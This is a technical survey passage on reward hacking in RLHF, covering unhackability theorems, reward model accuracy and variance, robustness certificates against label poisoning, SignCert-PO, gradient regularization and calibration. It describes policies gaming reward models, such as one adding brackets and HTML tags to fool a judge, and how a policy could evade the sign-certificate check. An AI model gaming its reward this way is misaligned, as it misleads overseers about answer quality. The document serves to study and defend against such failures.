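In reward hacking, a policy improves under the learned reward but gets worse under the true one. A developer might hope to rule this out without bounding the reward error. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls two rewards unhackable on a set of policies if raising the average of one never lowers the average of the other.

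This condition is almost impossible to meet. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem for sets that contain some policy and all small variations of it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Because small variations are enough for the theorem to apply, limiting the search to nearly optimal policies does not help.

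A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and learned rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2. One policy always gives the middle answer. Another gives the best answer 60 percent of the time and the worst 40 percent. The first policy has the higher average learned reward (1.5 compared with 1.2) but the lower average true reward (1 compared with 1.2).

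A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its answer probabilities, so for each reward there is one direction of change in those probabilities that raises the average fastest. Unless the true and learned rewards share the same direction, some small change to the probabilities raises one average and lowers the other. With a single prompt, they share it only when the learned reward is the true reward times a positive number, plus a constant.

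For any reward on a finite set of policies, such as a handful of saved checkpoints, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is a second, non-constant reward that is unhackable with the first but ranks the policies differently. For example, the second reward may treat two checkpoints as equal where the first prefers one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies must not all lie on one line. With a single prompt, this means that their lists of answer probabilities must not all be mixtures of the same two lists. If they are, every reward ranks the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no different, non-constant ranking is unhackable.

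A proof that covers only two policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the general definition of unhackability particularly strict, and proves that its repaired reward is unhackable on the set containing only the reference policy and the repaired reward's own optimum. If the optimum beats the reference policy under the repaired reward, it is no worse than the reference policy under the true reward.

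Under a worst-case bound, where no error exceeds e, a policy change that raises the learned reward can still lower the true reward, but by at most 2e.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. This is an average-case measure, and it ignores how far apart the two scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, the gradient is small and the policy barely changes during training. As the variance of the scores shrinks, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower limit on training time by ten.

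The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the starting policy and a large reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth ranked all answers exactly as ArmoRM did but compressed the differences between their scores. The table shows four of the rewards, all normalized to the same scale.

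| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate but compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the data, one learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 for an average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model, and the paper notes that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares. With longer training,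 the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell, so accuracy mattered more later.

For best-of-N, the same paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Larger experiments show the same contrast between methods. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, in most of which the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven other tests. The small coverage factor of best-of-16 may help explain this correlation, although the benchmark's answers came from many models, not only the one that supplied the best-of-16 candidates.

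Malik and colleagues then ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all gave about the same result, close to the DPO model's. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. These comparisons use the best checkpoint over several settings, which may hide some reward hacking late in training.

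Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *R-Align*. They compared two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out reasons before choosing between two answers and had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. They used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy in the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

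| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy, RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Correct choices with wrong reasons, RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but gives the answer's bulleted list as the reason. Such a judge looks accurate on a test set where good answers happen to have lists. During training, however, a policy can add lists to everything, and the judge's accuracy on the test set is then little guide to its accuracy on the policy's answers.

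Two judges are too few to establish the cause, and the reasons a judge writes may not determine its choice. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, decided which reasons were wrong by comparing them with its own. Lai and colleagues also trained judges to get both the choice and the reasons right. On HelpSteer3, the 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way gave wrong reasons for 29.2 percent of its correct choices, compared with 46.9 percent after training on choices alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76.3 and 75.5 percent respectively, and the policies trained with the new judges did better.

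### Updating the reward model as the policy moves

One way to keep the coverage factor small is to refit the reward model to the policy's current answers. Ackermann and colleagues do this without new human labels. They reuse the old comparisons and multiply the loss on each pair (A, B) by the importance weight

w = π(A) π(B) / (π₀(A) π₀(B)),

where π is the current policy. With these weights, the old data have the same average loss as fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers would. Retraining after every update would cost too much, so they alternate between many policy updates and one round of reward training. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, the method did better than standard PPO and DPO.

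They also bound how much worse the refitted reward model can be than the best one in its family. The bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but it is proportional to the largest possible weight. In the example with one overrated answer, a pair of this answer and an ordinary one has a weight of about 2,100 at β = 1. Only about seven of the 33,000 comparisons contain the overrated answer, so a few people's choices would largely determine the new reward model. If the data contain no such comparison, weighting cannot correct the error. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes the result more stable but brings back some of the bias.

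New labels on the policy's own answers avoid large weights. Zhao, Ye and colleagues analyse a two-round method whose first round collects enough comparisons of reference answers to bring the error below β on every answer. The policies that matter then stay within a factor of exp(4), about 55, of an intermediate policy trained on the first round, so comparisons of that policy's answers represent the final policy well. To bring the loss below ε, the method needs on the order of D²/β² comparisons in the first round and 1/(βε) in the second, apart from logarithms and a factor exponential in the largest reward. D is larger when the reference answers determine the rewards of other answers less well, so poor coverage adds comparisons to the first round without multiplying the number in the second. The proof assumes that the family of reward models contains the true reward, an assumption that Ackermann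 and colleagues drop.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that, under a KL penalty with weight β, a policy whose value is close to the best also covers the best policy's answers. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a value gap of 0.1, the square of the coverage factor is at most 1.9 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, which allows stronger optimization, the limit is about 490 million, so most of the guarantee is again lost.

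### Checkers that accept only correct answers

For some tasks, a program that checks answers can replace the learned reward. A checker is sound if every answer it accepts has a stated property. Lean, which verifies each step of a formal proof, is designed to be sound. Suppose the stated property is correctness, and the true reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others. If a sound checker gives a reward of 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, its reward is never higher than the true one. This is a worst-case guarantee in one direction, and it needs no coverage factor. A policy whose answers pass the checker 90 percent of the time is correct at least 90 percent of the time, however it was trained.

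A policy trained with a sound checker can still produce incorrect answers, which the checker would reject. If the developer also runs the checker on each finished answer and withholds those that fail, the guarantee covers every answer users see. That guarantee comes from the final check, so it would hold for an untrained policy too.

Soundness matters most on hard problems. Suppose a faulty checker accepts one in 10,000 of the reference policy's wrong answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. At every β, wrong answers make up about 1 percent of accepted answers if the reference policy solves the problem 1 percent of the time, but 99 percent if it solves the problem once in a million attempts. Actual training may do worse than this optimum if the policy converges on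 answers that exploit one flaw in the checker.

A sound checker can also reject correct answers. Training then favours the correct answers that the checker accepts, and the policy may drop a good method because the checker cannot verify it.

The guarantee covers only the stated property. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. If the policy also writes the statement, it can earn the reward by proving something easier. A program that compares final answers does not check the reasoning behind them, and it first has to find the final answer in the text. Malik and colleagues considered this extraction so brittle that they checked every item in their mathematics set by hand. Passing a set of software tests proves only that the code works on the inputs tested.

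Many requests have no property that a program could check. For example, no proof checker can verify whether a reply to someone who froze during a presentation is kind. Lai and colleagues consider human feedback essential in subjective domains.

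## Robustness certificates

When no program can check an answer, a developer may still try to prove that the learned reward model is robust. This can mean that the model gives nearly the same score after a small change to the prompt or answer, that it stays the same after someone alters some of its training labels, or that it resists a policy that searches all possible answers for undeserved high scores, as happens in reward hacking. Stability under small input changes or altered labels does not imply resistance to reward hacking.

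### Randomized smoothing

A reward model that compares two answers acts as a binary classifier. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes randomized smoothing, a standard way to make a classifier provably stable. The developer turns the prompt into its embedding, the list of numbers that the network works with, and makes many copies, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. The reward model compares the two answers on each copy, and the smoothed model returns the majority choice.

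If the majority choice has probability p under the noise, no change to the embedding shorter than

s Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the length is the certified radius. With s = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 1.16 at p = 0.99. The proof uses the fact that moving the prompt by a distance d moves the centre of the noise by the same distance. The old and new noise overlap, so the probability of the majority choice cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s). This stays above one half until d reaches the radius.

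*SafeMed-R1* (2025), which applies smoothing to a medical vision-language model, uses a lower confidence limit for p because the exact value is unknown. Its radius is therefore valid with confidence 1 − α. If α is 0.001 and the reward model makes the same choice on all of 1,000 noisy copies, the lower limit is 0.993 and the radius is 2.46s. Using 100,000 copies would increase the radius only to 3.81s.

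The certificate applies to the smoothed model, so the developer has to use that model in policy training and run many evaluations per comparison. Distance in the embedding also differs from distance in meaning, so replacing one word with a synonym may move the embedding by more than the radius. A large radius also doesn't show that the model ranks answers well. A reward model that always ranks the longer answer higher has an unlimited radius, because noise in the embedding does not change the length.

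### What the policy inherits from a stable reward

Most policy training uses scores rather than choices, so the developer needs a limit on how fast the scores change as the input changes. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the input gives such a limit. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a function has values between Vmin and Vmax, its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s changes by at most √(2/π) (Vmax − Vmin)/s per unit of distance. The paper applies this result to game-playing agents, but the argument works for any bounded score. For rewards between 0 and 1, s = 1.6 gives a limit of about 0.5 per unit of distance.

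Suppose the reward of every answer changes by at most L when the prompt moves by one unit, and the reference policy's log-probability of every answer changes by at most κ. The logarithm of the KL-regularized optimum is

log πᵦ(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Moving the prompt by one unit changes the first two terms together by at most κ + L/β. Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials of those two terms over all answers. Each part of the sum changes by a factor of at most exp(κ + L/β), and so does the whole sum. The log-probability of any answer therefore changes by at most

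2(κ + L/β).

The table uses L = 0.5 and κ = 0.2. Its last column applies to any set of answers, such as all refusals.

| β | Largest change in log-probability | Largest factor for one answer | Largest change in the probability of a set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4 | 34 points |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 33,000 | 99 points |
| 0.04 | 25.4 | 110 billion | over 99.99 points |

At β = 1, a small change to the prompt can raise the share of refusals from 33 percent to at most 67 percent. At β = 0.1, such a change could take the policy from almost never refusing to almost always refusing.

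These large factors reflect how much the policy can change, not a loose proof. Suppose answers A and B have equal rewards and even reference odds on one prompt. On a prompt one unit away, A scores 0.5 more and B scores 0.5 less, which L = 0.5 allows. The margin rises from 0 to 1, so the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.731 at β = 1, and to 0.99995 at β = 0.1. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines a policy's sensitivity as the effect that a change in reward has on it. For the KL-regularized optimum, the derivative of an answer's probability p with respect to its own reward is p(1 − p)/β, so the policy is most sensitive at p = 0.5.

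The limit κ is also strict, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. For an answer of 200 tokens, κ = 0.2 allows an average change of only 0.001 per token. Without a KL penalty, the formula gives no limit.

A certificate about order holds up better under strong optimization. If it covers every prompt within some radius, it carries over unchanged to the optimal policy at all those prompts, for any β. With best-of-N, the top answer in a fixed set of candidates stays on top if its lead is more than 2L, but the candidates themselves may change because the reference policy generates them from the new prompt.

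### Answers far from the tested ones

A developer can also add noise to the answers and certify a radius around each answer in a test set. Policy training then moves probability to answers outside those radii. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated one answer in 10,000 by 10 points, and at β = 1 the optimal policy gave that answer 69 percent of the time. This could happen even if every certificate for the other answers were correct. A certificate for the overrated answer would not help either, because it would only prove that the reward model overrates similar answers too.

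A single limit on how fast the reward model's scores can change, valid across all answers, is more useful than a separate certified radius around each answer. Suppose the learned reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers, and the true reward by at most L*. If the error at a tested answer is e₀, the error at a distance D from it is at most e₀ + (L + L*)D. With L = L* = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is uninformative from a distance of 1, because it is then at least 1 and the error can never exceed 1. The developer also has to assume a value for L*, because L* describes human judgement and smoothing the reward model cannot establish it.

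### When someone alters the training labels

People who supply comparisons can flip their choices to steer the policy. A strong certificate against this would prove that reward training returns the same model no matter how someone alters up to k labels. Policy training would then start from the same inputs and, with the same random seed, return the same policy. The guarantee therefore also holds for the policy, for every training method and every β, provided that the altered labels affect only reward training.

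Suppose A beats B by 61 votes to 40, and the developer gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Switching ten votes from A to B leaves A ahead by 51 to 50, so neither the reward model nor the policy changes. If A's reward were instead its lead in votes, the reward would fall from 21 to 1. At β = 10 and with even reference odds, the policy's probability of choosing A would fall from 0.89 to 0.52.

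The weights of a neural network normally change a little with any label, so an exact guarantee is rarely possible. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead compute an interval for each weight that contains every value an attacker could cause:

1. Set both ends of each interval to the starting weight.
2. For each batch, bound the gradient over all weights in the intervals and all permitted changes to the data.
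3. Move the ends of the intervals so that they include every resulting update.

If these intervals imply that no score can change by more than u, the bounds for worst-case reward error apply with u in place of e. A policy trained on the altered reward therefore loses at most 2u in value under the original learned reward, though the probability of an individual answer can still change greatly when β is small.

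The intervals can be much wider than necessary because the method assumes the worst examples for each weight separately, and the same few examples are unlikely to be the worst for every weight. Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on energy consumption, medical images and driving data. The intervals for a reward model with billions of weights might be too wide to be useful.

Certificates for single inputs are easier to obtain. The developer splits the data into many shards, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote, as in SISA. If 600 of 1,000 models rank A above B, altering 99 labels cannot reverse the vote, because each label affects only one model. This proves stability for one comparison. The guarantee carries through to the policy only if the certificates cover every query made during policy training.

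If every reward query in a training run has a certificate, altered labels have no effect on the run. The starting policy is the same, so its first answers are the same. The certificates ensure that those answers get the same rewards, so the first update and the next answers are also the same, and this repeats at every later step. A single different reward can change which answers the policy writes from then on. If 95 percent of a million queries have certificates, 50,000 do not, and even at 99.9999 percent, one query on average would still be uncovered. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits how much altered labels can change the probability of any possible reward model, and therefore of any possible policy.

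### Performance bounds with corrupted labels

Another line of work accepts that corrupted labels will change the policy and limits how much worse it can get. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, assume that each label independently has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary bad source. With n comparisons, they prove that the policy's average true reward falls short of a chosen comparison policy's by at most the order of

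K (√(log(M)/n) + α),

where M is the number of policies under consideration. K includes the coverage factor of the comparison policy and grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. More data shrinks the first term but not α.

The earlier bound contained √α instead of α. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the comparison policy's answers are on average 25 times as probable under that policy as under the reference policy, which makes the coverage factor √25 = 5. K is then about 37 if the algorithm's implied rewards have the same range as the true ones. With 1 percent corruption, the old term K√α is 3.7, which is larger than the whole range of rewards, and the new term Kα is 0.37. Weng and colleagues got this improvement by better analyzing an existing algorithm. The algorithm fits the policy directly to the labels, as DPO does, so there is no separate reward model whose certificate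 could carry through to the policy. Their paper is theoretical and leaves experiments for later work.

Privacy noise can make corruption more harmful. If an attacker corrupts labels after randomized response has flipped some of them, the corruption term grows by a factor of (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), or 2.2 at ε = 1. Correcting for the random flips scales up both the remaining signal and the attacker's changes. The term does not grow if the corruption comes first.

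A loss proportional to the corrupted share of the data is probably close to the best that any method can guarantee. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier work established that this dependence is optimal in related linear problems. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, also find a loss proportional to the number of flipped labels when feedback arrives during training. Their goal is to do well in the worst share q of outcomes. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the statistical part of their bound by 3.2 and the part due to corruption by 10.

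*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) gives a guarantee that covers every possible set of up to K flipped labels. It studies DPO with policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, apart from normalization. For these policies, flipping a pair's label changes that pair's gradient by βv, where v is the difference between the two answers' features. This change does not depend on the current weights, so a developer can compute before training how much each flip could change the gradient. The paper's method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest potential change, whether or not their labels were flipped.

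The KL divergence from the policy trained on clean data is provably at most ½(Δ/μ)² at every training step. Δ combines the effect of flipped labels among the remaining pairs with the bias from discarding good data, and μ measures the curvature of the training loss. The main experiment used 384 features and flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels. If the features vary in all directions, the explicit formula gives a bound above 300,000 nats for this setting, which is too loose to be informative.

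The measured results were far better than the proved limit. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest potential effect, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 nats, measured over sets of 100 candidate answers. The benefit was much smaller against an attack that steers the policy towards a chosen target, where Trim-K with a penalty on the weights reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the bias introduced by the defence could outweigh its benefit.

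The idea would also work for Cho and Sun's reward model with frozen features, because flipping a label changes the gradient by exactly the difference in features. A limit on the change in the reward weights would limit the change in every score, and therefore how much value the policy could lose. That limit would be useful only if the training loss curved strongly enough.

### Checking the sign of the advantage

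In April 2026, Ono and colleagues adapted the certified radius to reward hacking. They use GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If the reward model's errors give a bad answer a positive advantage, training makes that answer more likely. Ono and colleagues therefore ask how much the reward model would have to change before that advantage changes sign.

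Their reward model computes w·h + b, where h is the list of features from its last layer. The radius ranges over changes to the weights w, with the prompt, the answers and the features fixed. If h̄ is the average of h over the group, the smallest change to w that can flip the sign of an answer's advantage A has length

radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose ‖h − h̄‖ = 2 and ε = 0.05. An answer with an advantage of 0.3 has a radius of 0.15 and keeps two-thirds of its advantage. An answer with an advantage of 0.05 has a radius of 0.025, so its multiplier is −1, which reverses the update. The method sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen share of answers, 40 percent in one set of runs, gets a negative multiplier.

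Ono and colleagues prove the formula for the radius and prove that the multiplied advantage is the worst value possible when w changes by up to ε. They do not prove that the true reward corresponds to any w within that distance. The batch determines ε, so ε is not an estimate of the reward model's error.

The formula also implies that a policy could exploit the reward model with answers the method still treats as trustworthy. Since A equals w·(h − h̄), the radius is the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄. It is largest when an answer's features differ from the average exactly in the direction of w, which is also the direction that raises the score fastest. A policy that learned to shift its features that way would produce answers with the largest possible radius, however bad they were.

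In practice, the reward model's judgements of answers with larger radii agreed more often with those of a stronger model used as a proxy for human judgement. The radius also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with sign stability under changes to all the reward model's weights, and 0.67 under noise in the input embeddings. The table shows how often the stronger model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

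| Task and policy | Before policy training | Standard GRPO variant | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

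On the instruction task, standard training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO ranked first in five of the six settings. Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the same win rates, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do.

The method still needs a KL penalty. When the penalty's weight β was 0.001, the true reward collapsed with and without the sign correction. Ono and colleagues also note that a large error in one score can shift the group's average and flip the signs of other answers' advantages. If the reward model overrates one of eight answers by 10 points, the average rises by 1.25, and every other answer whose advantage should have been between 0 and 1.25 gets a negative advantage.

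### Training towards flat regions

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026) holds the reward model fixed and considers changes to the policy's weights. The policy is at a flat maximum if any small change to its weights lowers the average learned reward only slightly. The idea is that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks, where a small change in an answer causes a large jump in the score.

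The method favours flat regions by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. Each update computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two gradients to reduce the penalty. In the paper's mathematics runs, the penalty raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

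The theory connects flatness to accuracy in two steps. If a maximum is flat enough, the policy rarely produces a sharp pair, meaning two answers within a distance δ whose learned rewards differ by more than K. The second step assumes that the true reward changes by at most L* per unit of distance, so a sharp pair must involve an error. If P is the probability of drawing a sharp pair and K exceeds L*δ, the reward model's average Bradley-Terry loss is higher than the true reward's by at least

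2(σ(K) − σ(L*δ))² P.

With K = 2, L*δ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess loss is at least 0.013. When P is zero, this lower bound is also zero, but the excess loss can still be large. Sharp pairs imply errors, but the theorem does not establish whether the reward is accurate for a policy without them. According to the paper, the method might favour regions that are flat but wrong, and the gradient would then be misleading, though the paper's experiments did not show this.

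The first step also assumes a smooth reward and a policy that chooses points in a continuous space with Gaussian noise. A language model chooses discrete tokens, and texts have no obvious distance between them, so the evidence for language models is experimental. When the gradient shrank during a summarization run, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers shrank too. The paper also suggests that resetting the reference policy works better than lowering β because it leads training to flatter regions.

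| Test after training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 1.5B, win rate | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B, win rate | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a language-model judge, 0.5B, accuracy | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a language-model judge, 1.5B, accuracy | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics with a rule-based reward, 1.5B, accuracy | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

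All these policies are Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5B model solved 37.5 percent of the mathematics problems before training, but training with the judge and no penalty almost destroyed this ability. In one run, the smaller model learned to add brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the judge. The gradient penalty avoided this without a KL penalty, but a policy trained this way has no known β, so the bound of 2(κ + L/β) does not apply to it.

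### Smoothing what the policy sees

A developer who wants the finished policy to be stable can apply smoothing to the policy itself. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that play simple games. At every step, the agent adds Gaussian noise to its observation before choosing an action. Suppose that without an attack it reaches some total reward with probability p. If an attacker changes the observations by a total length of at most B over the whole game, the agent still reaches that reward with probability at least

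Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/s).

With p = 0.95, this is 0.74 when B equals s and 0.36 when B is twice s. The formula is the same as for a single input, but the proof is harder because an attacker can watch how the agent reacts to the noise and adapt later changes, so the attacked observations may not be a shifted copy of the original ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting does not help in the worst case, because an attacker who uses the whole budget on the first observation can do just as much damage.

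This certificate does not contain L, κ or β, and it holds however the agent was trained. In two of the four games, its lower bound on the smoothed agent's score exceeded an ordinary agent's score under an actual attack. The budget B covers a whole game, so spreading it evenly over 100 steps limits each change to a length of B/10. Kumar and colleagues found that the certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, and a language model that works through many steps would face the same difficulty.

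The certificate applies to whatever total reward the developer measures. In Pong, this is the real outcome, estimated from 10,000 games. If a developer scored a language model's answers with a learned reward model, the certificate would guarantee a high learned reward under attack, including any reward the policy had gained by exploiting the reward model's errors.

In CROP, Wu, Li and colleagues certify single actions as well as total reward. They average the estimated value of each action over noisy observations and rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action has value q₁ and the next best q₂, no change shorter than

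(s/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can alter the choice. For values of 0.8 and 0.4 and s = 0.5, the radius is 0.27. More noise makes the averages more stable but also brings them closer together, so the largest radius comes from an intermediate amount. Certifying every action also protects the total reward, but this approach fails if one step lacks a certificate, even when that step hardly matters. CROP therefore also computes lower bounds on total reward that allow some actions to change.

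Adding noise to an agent's observations after training can make it much worse at its task. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that earlier smoothed agents scored substantially lower without an attack and gained little robustness. They improved both the scores and the robustness by training the agents to cope with the noise. They also found that earlier tests had used weak attacks. In the game Freeway, a standard attack lowered their own agent's score from 34 to 32, but an attack designed for smoothed agents lowered it to 6.6. Such an attack does not contradict a certificate if its changes exceed the certified radius. For example, changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 0.05 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 4.2.

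For language models, the developer must first decide when two outputs count as the same, because a policy can express one answer in many ways. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a separate classifier to compare outputs, which turns text into labels that smoothing can handle. They also show that smoothing can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy samples with little loss in the certified radius. Their theory requires a known bound on the classifier's error rate, so certifying the policy directly still depends on another model's accuracy.

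## Calibration

A reward model that is sometimes wrong can still be a reliable guide if its scores show correctly how often it is wrong. Suppose each score stands for the probability that an answer is correct. The reward model is calibrated if, among answers with score t, a share t is correct. More generally, let q(y) be the true quality of answer y, on the same scale as the reward. Calibration then means

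E[q(y) | r(y) = t] = t for every score t.

Calibration concerns averages, so two of ten answers with a score of 0.8 can be wrong. Calibrated scores can also be uninformative. If the reference policy is right 60 percent of the time, a reward model that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but the optimal policy under KL-regularized training is the reference policy itself.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A developer sorts test answers into bins by score, usually ten, and computes

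ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average score in bin b − average quality in bin b|,

where n_b of the n answers fall in bin b.

The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons are not probabilities of correctness. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, therefore measured calibration on pairs, using the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores as the model's confidence in its choice. For single answers, a developer needs labelled examples to map scores to probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, applied the sigmoid directly to the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model and got a prediction that 90 percent of answers were correct, when 47 percent were.

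A policy is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. A calibrated reward model does not guarantee that the policy trained on it will be calibrated.

### Why perfect calibration survives optimization

Fix one prompt, and suppose the reward model is perfectly calibrated on the reference policy's answers to it. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the reference probability of every answer with score t by the same number, exp(t/β)/Z. The proportions among those answers stay the same, so their average quality is still t. This holds at every score, and therefore

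average true quality under πᵦ = average reward under πᵦ.

Best-of-N has the same property. Given its score, each candidate is a random draw from the reference answers with that score, and the other candidates' scores give no further information about it. Best-of-N selects by score alone and breaks ties at random, so a returned answer with score t has expected quality t.

Both arguments hold however strong the optimization is. The average reward under πᵦ never falls as β shrinks, because its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward. Average true quality equals average reward, so it never falls either. The reward model may still be badly wrong about individual answers, but these errors average out because both methods treat equally scored answers alike.

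### What breaks the guarantee

The proof requires the reward model to be calibrated on each prompt, but developers usually test calibration on answers pooled from many prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the reference policy always answers the easy one correctly and the hard one wrongly. The reward model scores 80 percent of the easy prompt's answers and 20 percent of the hard prompt's answers at 0.8, and the rest at 0.2. In the pooled data, 80 percent of the answers scored 0.8 are right and 20 percent of the answers scored 0.2 are right, so the reward model looks perfectly calibrated. Best-of-16 sampling then returns answers with an average score of 0.79, but only half of them are right.

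Actual training can also favour some answers over others with the same score. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses training with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and no term that encourages variety. It states that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer. The proof shows only that such a policy is optimal, because any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward. Suppose ten answers to a prompt have a score of 0.8 and eight of them are right. If training settles on one of them for reasons unrelated to quality, the policy is right for 80 percent of such prompts. If it settles on the shortest, and short answers tend to be wrong, accuracy could fall as low as zero.

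Calibration on the reference policy's answers is also weak evidence of calibration on answers that policy never gave in testing. LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model for summaries on translations of its usual English texts. Its calibration error rose from 14.5 to 20.0 percent when they translated the summaries, but fell to 10.8 percent when they translated only the texts to be summarized. They also replaced, inserted and deleted random words. A few such changes to the summaries reduced accuracy faster than confidence, but with many changes confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. A trained policy's answers are still fluent, so they probably resemble the lightly altered summaries more than the heavily altered ones.

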